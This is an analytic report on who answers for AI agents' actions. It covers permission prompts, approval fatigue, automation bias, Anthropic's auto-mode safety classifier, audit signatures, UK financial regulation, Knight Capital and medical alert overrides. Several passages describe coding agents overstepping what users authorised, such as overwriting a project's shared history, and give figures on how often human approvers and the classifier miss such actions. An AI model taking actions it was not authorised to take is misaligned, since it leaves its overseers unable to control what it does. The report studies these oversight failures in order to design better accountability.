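By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a request when they can see its purpose and still have time to change it. That is a reason for Ms Okafor's hospital to ask her to approve a purchasing plan instead of each payment.

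Many users also turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

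*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people at work. It followed 400 people as they repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for public software projects. From each person's earlier reviews to their later ones, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes half as often. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

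Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues think this points to declining effort more than to deserved trust. That seems too confident, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better, and Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

### Fatigue and automation bias

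People can fail to check because they trust the agent or because of approval fatigue, where reviewers scrutinize requests less as they accumulate. Even someone who thinks the agent is unreliable may stop reading by the fortieth prompt, much as doctors click past drug-safety alerts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It can affect even the first request of the day. Approving four orders would hardly tire Ms Okafor, but she might not look in the storeroom before accepting the agent's claim that the hospital needs ten more pumps.

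In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that separates automation bias from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target and watched gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18.

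The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right a little over 80% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They seem to have relied on it because it saved them from looking at the gauges. Removing the aid would have been a poor remedy, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, compared with 84 for students without it.

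Expertise reduces people's tendency to accept wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

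Automation bias may be weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is another reason to expect developers to catch more than Anthropic's testers did.

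Fatigue and automation bias also need different remedies. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it does not help a person who believes whatever is in the request. The hospital could counter automation bias by showing Ms Okafor a stock count that did not come from the agent, or by asking her, before she sees the order, how many pumps she needs.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like fatigue, but fatigue is a poor explanation for why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Automation bias may explain some of those approvals. Some testers may also not have understood the command, a problem that Zhong and colleagues found in reports from real users.

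### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| What they said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
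| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People seem to ration their attention, which is sensible if they can tell which requests are risky. They check deletions and anything unexpected more closely, and check less when the agent works in an isolated environment. But deadlines can override this. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything".

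These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of people have become less careful. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about software that learns from a user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a preference. If the hospital adopted Yan's idea of turning repeated approvals into a rule, it would need to show Ms Okafor what the rule would allow, because forty quick approvals are poor evidence that she wants the next order to go through without her seeing it.

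### Whether having to answer makes people check

Experiments on whether naming an answerable person makes that person check have had mixed results. Someone who expects questions has a reason to read what they approve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with.

The most encouraging study is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than students who were not accountable.

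Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Professional pilots may feel accountable whatever an experimenter tells them. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but conscientiousness could explain both the feeling and the checking.

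In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2000 experiment since 2024, which is a serious gap given how many organizations now rely on human approval. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a related trial registered by researchers at IIMB, an Indian business school, is testing whether people who are accountable for an AI tool's errors rely on it differently when they forecast demand for a product. It is due to run until December 2027. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested financial penalties and time limits on people who used AI advice to spot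 fake reviews. Pressure sometimes improved their use of the advice and sometimes made it worse.

The wider research on accountability helps to explain these mixed results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Three conditions matter most here:

| | More likely to improve thinking | Less likely to |
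|---|---|---|
| What the person answers for | How they reached the decision | Only how it turned out |
| When they learn that they must answer | Before they decide | Afterwards, when they have a decision to defend |
| What they know about the audience | Its views are unknown | Its views are known |

People who don't know what their audience thinks have to anticipate objections, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. If they know the audience's views, they can say what it wants to hear, and if they have already decided, they tend to look for justifications. Philip Tetlock, one of the two reviewers, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the ones that do require careful design.

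The 2000 experiment only partly fits this pattern, because its students improved even though they answered for their performance or accuracy. Perhaps that was enough because the right procedure, looking at the gauges, was obvious. Ms Okafor's job has no obvious procedure, so asking how she checked an order would probably help her more than blaming her for a bad one.

But asking about procedure can also go wrong. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in most experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of. Employees usually do know, so if the hospital's rule is to open the recall notices and tick a box, Ms Okafor can do both without reading anything. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that accountability for process can turn into bureaucratic ritual,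 and suggest combining it with some accountability for results.

They also explain how accountability can seem to improve checking when it has only changed which mistakes people make. An intelligence analyst who fears blame for missing a threat may report more threats without getting better at recognizing them. If the hospital blames Ms Okafor for every bad purchase but never for a delay, she can protect herself by refusing anything doubtful, including pumps that patients need.

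People who approve an algorithm's decisions can also have an incentive not to overrule it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes a Polish employment service that used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they got. Advisers were allowed to override the algorithm, but if they followed it, they had nothing to explain, even when it was wrong. Overrides attracted attention from higher up, so some managers discouraged or even prohibited them.

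The hospital should therefore ask Ms Okafor about her approvals as well as her refusals. It could tell her in advance that an auditor will pick a few of both at random each month and ask how she decided. It could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally put a fake bad order among the real ones. If she missed it, the hospital would first have to find out whether the prompt was clear and how many other prompts she had to handle that day.

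The person who approves an agent's work also needs time to check it. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports on an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which managers looked for errors in documents. In the control group, 98% asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% when it had a cost. Managers whose firms already treat AI as an employee also checked documents 16% less intensively when they thought an AI "team member", rather than an AI tool, had written them. The label made little difference across the whole sample, so the 16% result needs repeating.

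### When a classifier approves instead

Suppose a hospital's agents propose 10,000 payments a year, and 20 of them are bad. If human approvers and classifiers performed as they did in Anthropic's experiment, a human approver would let through about 17 of the bad payments and a classifier about two, though a classifier built for code might do much worse with payments. Only the payments approved by the human would have a person's name on them, but that is little reason to accept about 15 more bad payments.

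Somebody still has to answer for what the classifier lets through. An obvious candidate is the person who chose to use it, because they gave up the chance to check for themselves. This is convincing when a developer uses auto mode on a live customer database, since Anthropic recommends that people review such high-stakes changes themselves. It is less convincing when the user never chose auto mode. From 14 August, new sessions on the affected plans started in auto mode unless someone had set a different default, and users who don't know what that default does haven't really decided to keep it.

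Users also influence the classifier without realizing it, because it reads their messages to work out what they have authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which did not authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. Users should answer for vague instructions, but not for consent that the classifier wrongly inferred from them.

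The deployer has more control than most users. Its administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, set which systems the classifier trusts and add actions it must always block. The deployer also chooses the agent's credentials, which determine how much damage a harmful command can do if the classifier misses it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to organizations and technical design as well as to users, which is another reason not to hold only the user responsible.

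Anthropic, the vendor, made decisions that neither of them could make. It wrote the classifier's fixed instructions for recognizing consent and decided how cautious the classifier should be. In the version Anthropic describes, a quick first stage missed 6.6% of real cases of overstepping and blocked 8.5% of ordinary acts. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first has flagged, cut the wrongly blocked acts to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That may well be a good trade-off, but someone at Anthropic should have to defend it.

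On the other hand, Anthropic cannot know which of a customer's databases would be a disaster to lose. It has also published the 17% figure and warned that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of critical systems, so a customer who ignores the warning has a weaker complaint.

For most acts, the deployer should name whoever decided to let the classifier approve them. That decision is like signing a mandate, except that Ms Okafor can read a $100,000 limit and know what it will stop, and nobody can do that with a classifier. The person named should therefore at least know how often the classifier fails on the kind of act in question. Anthropic's figures for dangerous commands are almost no help in estimating how often a classifier would miss a recalled pump. If the digital systems manager turned the classifier on without testing it on purchases, he should have to explain why. The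 vendor should answer for a classifier that does worse than advertised.

If a classifier approved the payment, the hospital's log should show that, along with the classifier's version and who turned it on. If the log instead records "approved by okafor", Ms Okafor will have to account for a check she never had the chance to make.

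## Named accountability in finance

Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Finance offers evidence from real work. The UK and the US both began telling investors who had led each company's audit, so researchers could compare audits before and after the change.

In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and reports whether investors can trust them. Dozens of people may work on it, but one partner leads the audit and decides what the report will say. UK audit reports used to carry only the firm's name. For financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008, the lead partner has had to sign in their own name too, so anyone reading the accounts can see whose judgment they are relying on. The law that introduced this rule also protects partners from any new civil liability for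 signing, so the change comes close to testing the effect of answerability alone.

### A signature on the report

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, looked for signs of it. In the first year after the UK rule took effect, four measures changed:

- Abnormal accruals fell. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands, and managers can use them to flatter profits. The abnormal part is whatever a statistical model of the business can't explain.
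- Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, a profit target that managers are tempted to reach by adjusting the figures.
- Auditors qualified more of their reports, which means they stated a reservation about the accounts.
- Reported earnings became more informative to investors.

Audit fees also rose significantly. The fees alone can't show whether partners did more work or charged more for the risk to their reputations.

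The first signed reports appeared soon after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Carcello and Li therefore compared UK companies with similar companies in the US and the rest of Europe over the same period. The results were generally consistent with better audits in the UK. This makes the crisis a less likely explanation, though the crisis did not affect every country equally.

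### A name on a separate form

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, proposed its own signature rule. Accounting groups objected, and the board adopted a weaker requirement. Since 31 January 2017, its Rule 3211 has required accounting firms to name the lead partner on a separate form. Firms have 35 days after the audited annual report comes out to file the form, according to the trade news site CFO Dive.

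Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tested the rule in *What's in a Name?* using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in two groups. One of their control groups was large companies that had already named their audit partners voluntarily. If a measure of audit quality improved by five points at companies newly disclosing the partner's name, and by four points at companies that had disclosed it all along, at most one point would likely be due to the rule.

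Cunningham and colleagues found no general improvement. Any immediate effect on quality or fees appeared only with certain measures, control groups or kinds of company. Chan Li worked on both this study and the UK one, so opposite expectations among the researchers are unlikely to explain the different results.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, studied the same US rule and found more of an effect. They report that in its first year audit quality and fees rose significantly and auditors finished sooner. The choice of control group may explain the disagreement, since Cunningham and colleagues' own results varied with it. I would put less weight on the gains from the US rule because they did not hold up against several control groups.

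Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022) report a third, more troubling result in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*. After the rule, auditors issued more going-concern warnings, which express doubt that a company can stay in business, and more of them were false alarms. A false alarm can push a company towards bankruptcy, because banks may refuse to lend to it. These auditors seem to resemble Tetlock and Mellers's intelligence analyst, who reports more threats without getting better at recognizing them.

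This also makes the UK evidence a little harder to interpret. Auditors who qualify more reports may be more honest or just more defensive, and defensive auditors might also make companies cut back on doubtful accruals. Defensiveness doesn't explain as easily why earnings became more informative, so the UK rule probably improved audits to some extent.

### Why signing may do more than disclosure

The simplest explanation for the difference between the countries is that some partners sign the report themselves, while others have their firm fill in a form. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) supports this with an experiment. Participants in a simulated audit market misreported less when they had to disclose their identity, and less still when they also had to sign. The effect came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms, which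 suggests that signing has little effect on people who care little about others' expectations.

According to CFO Dive, Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggested that naming partners on a separate form may not have changed their sense of accountability much. They also suggested that US partners may already have felt accountable enough. That is plausible, since investors could sue their firms and PCAOB inspectors could examine their work.

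A hospital that uses AI agents could learn from this to have Ms Okafor sign her agent's mandate herself, instead of letting someone in the IT department type her name into a register. But the audit studies offer little evidence about naming a person who lacks authority, knowledge or power, because an audit partner runs the audit, understands accounts and can refuse to sign. The partner's firm and the client already knew who the partner was before either rule, so only the public learned the name from the rules. An organization in which nobody knows who is in charge of an agent might gain more from naming someone, or might gain nothing if it names the wrong person.

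### The Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is a closer model than audit, because the person who answers for an agent has a continuing responsibility, while an audit partner signs for one piece of work. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019.

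Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, a document setting out the parts of the business they are accountable for. The firm must get a regulator's approval before the manager starts the role. The main regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

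If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the senior manager responsible for that area, but it has to prove that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. An early version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

This is a sensible standard for delegated work. A manager in charge of complaints has to show that she hired enough people, set them sensible rules, reviewed reports on their work and acted when the reports were bad. She does not have to handle every complaint or predict which ones will go wrong. She can still meet this standard when an agent handles the complaints.

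### The TSB migration

Regulators have rarely penalized anyone under the regime. In the first case, in 2018, the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own conduct. A later case, against the chief information officer of the bank TSB, is much more useful for thinking about agents.

In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed at once. Customers had trouble using online banking, the phone service and the branches, and the bank took until December to get back to normal. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform and ran it with help from many other suppliers. In 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million.

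In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's ability to do the job, and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to operate the platform. Abarca could have asked for better evidence that the system would work, even though he had not built it and could not have known which part would fail.

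The same reasoning applies to a firm that buys an agent from a vendor. The person responsible can't inspect the language model, but can ask how the vendor tested it, on what kind of task, and what has changed since. Test results would be much better evidence than a letter from the vendor expressing confidence.

Abarca does not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone well, because he had real authority over the technology. Even so, an executive can find it hard to challenge a supplier that belongs to his own bank's owner, and the regulators did not fine the chief executive. The penalty also came five years after the failure. By then, other managers had made many similar decisions without knowing what the PRA would consider enough.

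### Which manager answers for an AI system

The FCA and the PRA have declined to create a separate senior manager role for AI. In an early 2026 analysis, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief risk officer and the executive in charge of operations, who usually runs a firm's technology. But it thinks every senior manager is responsible for the AI used in their own area. A manager in charge of insurance claims probably couldn't avoid that responsibility by blaming the head of technology.

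That seems right, for the same reason that the hospital should name Ms Okafor and not the digital systems manager. The claims manager knows what a fair decision on a claim looks like. This means one failure could involve several senior managers, so a firm should write down who decides what before it deploys the system. If the claims manager can't suspend an agent without the technology department's consent, her Statement of Responsibilities makes her responsible for more than she can control.

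### From operator to observer

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change the Senior Managers Regime's basic model of accountability, but many were working out how to comply as they automated more.

Mills describes five roles that people can have in relation to AI, and judges how well the regime works in each:

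| Human role | Example | How the Senior Managers Regime holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Asks AI to summarize a product's terms | Works well |
| Collaborator | Compares savings products together with AI | Works well |
| Consultant | Gives preferences while AI builds a plan for switching providers | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| Approver | Authorizes a transfer that AI has prepared | Accountability is still clear, but oversight is harder |
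| Observer | Monitors AI that acts within limits set in advance | The firm will probably struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control |

Accountability starts to weaken at the approver stage and becomes much harder to maintain at the observer stage. According to Mills, this is because the model may be opaque, its performance may drift after the firm has tested it, and a single loan may depend on connected systems from the lender and several suppliers. The regulator might then be unable to tell who was really responsible, or the responsible manager might be unable to exercise control.

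Mills also writes that accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise" at the observer stage. It can be both if "clear" means only that the Statement of Responsibilities will still name a manager, however autonomous the agent is.

I doubt the approver is always in a stronger position than the observer. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a manager whose staff approve payments that readily has very little control over the payments. A manager whose agents run unattended, but can't spend more than a modest total or pay anyone new, may have much more control. Mills recognizes that approval fatigue and automation bias can weaken oversight. A regulator would learn more by asking how many planted bad payments the firm's approvers caught, and what its limits would have stopped, than by asking which role its staff have.

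Mills recommends keeping the regime and clarifying how it applies. One reason is that a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, while an executive who is personally accountable would find that harder to do. Mills also wants firms to test agents before deployment and during live operation, and to detect when an agent moves outside expected bounds.

Mills suggests that the FCA define minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These would include mandates that have a stated scope and limits, can be revoked, and can be verified by other systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already provides something similar for purchases. Mills would prefer to develop common standards through the FCA's existing work on open finance, which lets customers share their financial data between firms, but concedes that agents may spread before those standards are ready.

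### What counts as a reasonable step

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers who use AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee had heard evidence that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. Worry about personal liability may also have discouraged some firms from adopting AI.

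Firms liked the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI, but found it hard to apply the existing ones to new situations. The FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. The paper covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

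On 24 November the FCA added a page about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company supplies the system. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. They should also decide how to recognize a customer's own agent, check what the customer has allowed it to do and help the customer if something goes wrong.

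The FCA gives consumers similar advice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate guidance in which people can either approve each transaction (a checkpoint, in this report's terms) or let an agent act within limits they have chosen (a mandate). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) also reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

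Critics think senior managers still don't know what the FCA expects of them. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the October paper does little to clarify this and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who introduces an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Experts have warned her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and she has put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result sooner, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and they suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the point is open to dispute under the current rules.

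I think the answer depends on how soon she noticed, which the example leaves out. Suppose the tool is due to decide 100,000 claims. If her staff check a sample every day and stop the tool after 2,000 claims, about 100 customers are worse off, and she can probably defend her decision. If nobody checks until it has finished, about 5,000 are worse off, which she would find much harder to defend because the experts had told her to expect failures.

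The FCA's vagueness has some merit. A fixed list of reasonable steps would soon be out of date, and following it could become the kind of ritual that Tetlock and Mellers warn about. But managers can prepare to answer only if they have some idea of what they will be asked, and there have been too few enforcement cases for them to learn the standard that way. The FCA could publish short cases like Addleshaw Goddard's and say whether it would take action against the manager, and what extra fact would change its decision. Managers could then reason from examples without having a checklist to follow.

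### Limits on automated trading

US stock markets have a more exact rule for one kind of delegated act. Trading firms let software place orders far faster than anyone can approve them, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on limits set in advance. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must:

- reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset total of credit or capital;
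- reject orders that look like mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- let only authorized people and accounts trade.

The broker must manage these controls itself and review them regularly. Each year its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has reviewed them. The rule therefore combines a mandate, a gate that enforces it and a named person who vouches for both.

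A failure at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, tested this arrangement on 1 August 2012. A few days earlier, its staff had installed new software on the servers that sent orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which was still on the missed server. That function was supposed to stop when it had traded the number of shares a customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function.

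When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought around $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost about $460 million getting out of these positions and needed a rescue from other investors within days.

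As with the pump orders, checking each order individually could not have caught the problem. Knight had a $2 million limit on the total held in the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. A monitoring tool displayed the positions after the trades had gone through, but someone had to watch it and react. If losses had been proportional to the size of the positions, a working $2 million limit would have kept them to roughly $140,000.

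Knight's staff were present and had the authority to stop the trading, but they didn't know what was causing it. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers on which it was working properly. That switched on the old function there too and made things worse. They would have done better with an instruction to disconnect the system before looking for the cause.

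In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. It found, among other things, that the chief executive had certified for 2012 only that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, when he was required to certify that its controls complied. The SEC did not charge him or any other individual.

A single disaster can't show that the rule fails in general, because nobody counts the runaway programs that a limit has stopped. But the certificate didn't lead anyone at Knight to discover that the $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything. A chief executive can't read the code on eight servers, and a certificate about processes requires only that the firm have some in writing.

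A certificate would be more useful if the signer had to attach a test result. Each year, the hospital's digital systems manager could use a dummy supplier to try placing an order that would take the purchasing agent over its $100,000 total, then sign a statement that the gate blocked it. Someone at Knight could have run an equivalent test on a spare server in an afternoon.

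## Sign-off in medicine

An audit partner signs a handful of reports a year, while a hospital doctor may sign dozens of prescriptions in a day, so researchers have thousands of medical signatures to study. Doctors and nurses also often sign after software has raised a warning or a colleague has done the work, so much of what researchers have found applies to people who approve what AI agents do.

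### Alerts that doctors override

If a doctor prescribes a drug that could react badly with another one the patient takes, the hospital's software usually interrupts with an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors override most alerts, sometimes more than 90% of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at UZ Leuven, a Belgian university hospital, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in two years, even though all of these alerts concerned drug combinations classed as very severe. The number of alerts doesn't explain this rate well, because fewer than one in a hundred of the 4.2 million prescriptions written in that time set off an alert of this kind. About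 half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners prescribed together, and doctors may often have been switching a patient from one to the other.

A doctor can also override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. For another 27.1%, the reason was that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. If those reasons are true, doctors followed the advice in most of the overrides. But a doctor in a hurry can pick any reason from a list, and only the patient's later records would show whether anyone did the monitoring.

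Doctors pay more attention to some alerts than others. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the alerts concerned common painkillers such as ibuprofen, and appeared only for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. In 845 of those cases, the patient had taken a painkiller of this type before. For everyone else, prescribers overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, about 4%. The override rate was also the same in 2024 as in 2020, so there is no sign that people gradually stopped reading. (A patient who has tolerated a drug before can still come to harm from it, so some of those 845 overrides may have been mistakes.)

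Hospitals can try to get doctors to pay more attention to serious alerts by sorting alerts into tiers by severity. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals that used the same rules about drug interactions. One blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted doctors about the next tier, and displayed the mildest warnings without interrupting. The other interrupted doctors in the same way for every warning. Doctors accepted 29% of interrupting alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. That is an improvement, but doctors at the first hospital still overrode most of the alerts they could.

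A hospital that sets a target for fewer alert overrides could meet it and still leave patients worse off. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that made it very hard to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed.

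Ms Okafor's hospital should reserve its strictest blocks for actions that are nearly always wrong and can safely wait, such as paying for recalled pumps.

### A second person who already knows the answer

For high-risk drugs, many hospitals require two nurses to check the patient, the drug and the dose. This resembles the two-person approval that the EU's AI Act requires for some identifications, but its value depends largely on how the second nurse checks. In an independent check, she works out the dose from the prescription without knowing her colleague's answer. In a "primed" check, her colleague tells her that the dose is five milligrams and she confirms it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a completed form does not show which kind took place.

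The evidence that double checks work is weak. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Nurses would therefore have to double-check more than 1,100 doses to prevent one error, and the original researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered to patients. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes an Australian hospital that switched from double to single checks and recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. Those numbers are too small to be conclusive, and they came from incident reports, which leave out errors that nobody noticed.

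A systematic review summarized in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to conclude that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the studies it compared did not define an independent check or did not measure whether nurses performed one.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues measured double-checking by observing nurses at a children's hospital, in a study published in 2021. The hospital's rules required a double check for more than 3,500 of the doses they observed. Only about 1% of these got an independent check, while more than nine in ten got a primed one. Primed checks were not associated with fewer errors. The study is therefore good evidence against primed checks, but it provides almost no evidence about independent ones because there were so few.

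Nurses have understandable reasons for taking the shortcut. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague free and the belief that a particular drug isn't risky. Some staff may not know what a full check involves. In a 2025 simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps of a double check. A second signature can make the first person less careful if each expects the other to catch mistakes.

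A person who approves an agent's proposal has nearly always seen the agent's answer before forming their own judgment, because the approval screen shows it first. The same is true of a second approver who sees the same screen.

### Fifty denials a minute

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's list of accepted treatments for that diagnosis doesn't include it, a company doctor can sign a denial. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes per claim.

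Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. When patients sued in July 2023, Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. These points limit how much harm PxDx could have done, but they do not explain what a doctor could learn about a patient in 1.2 seconds.

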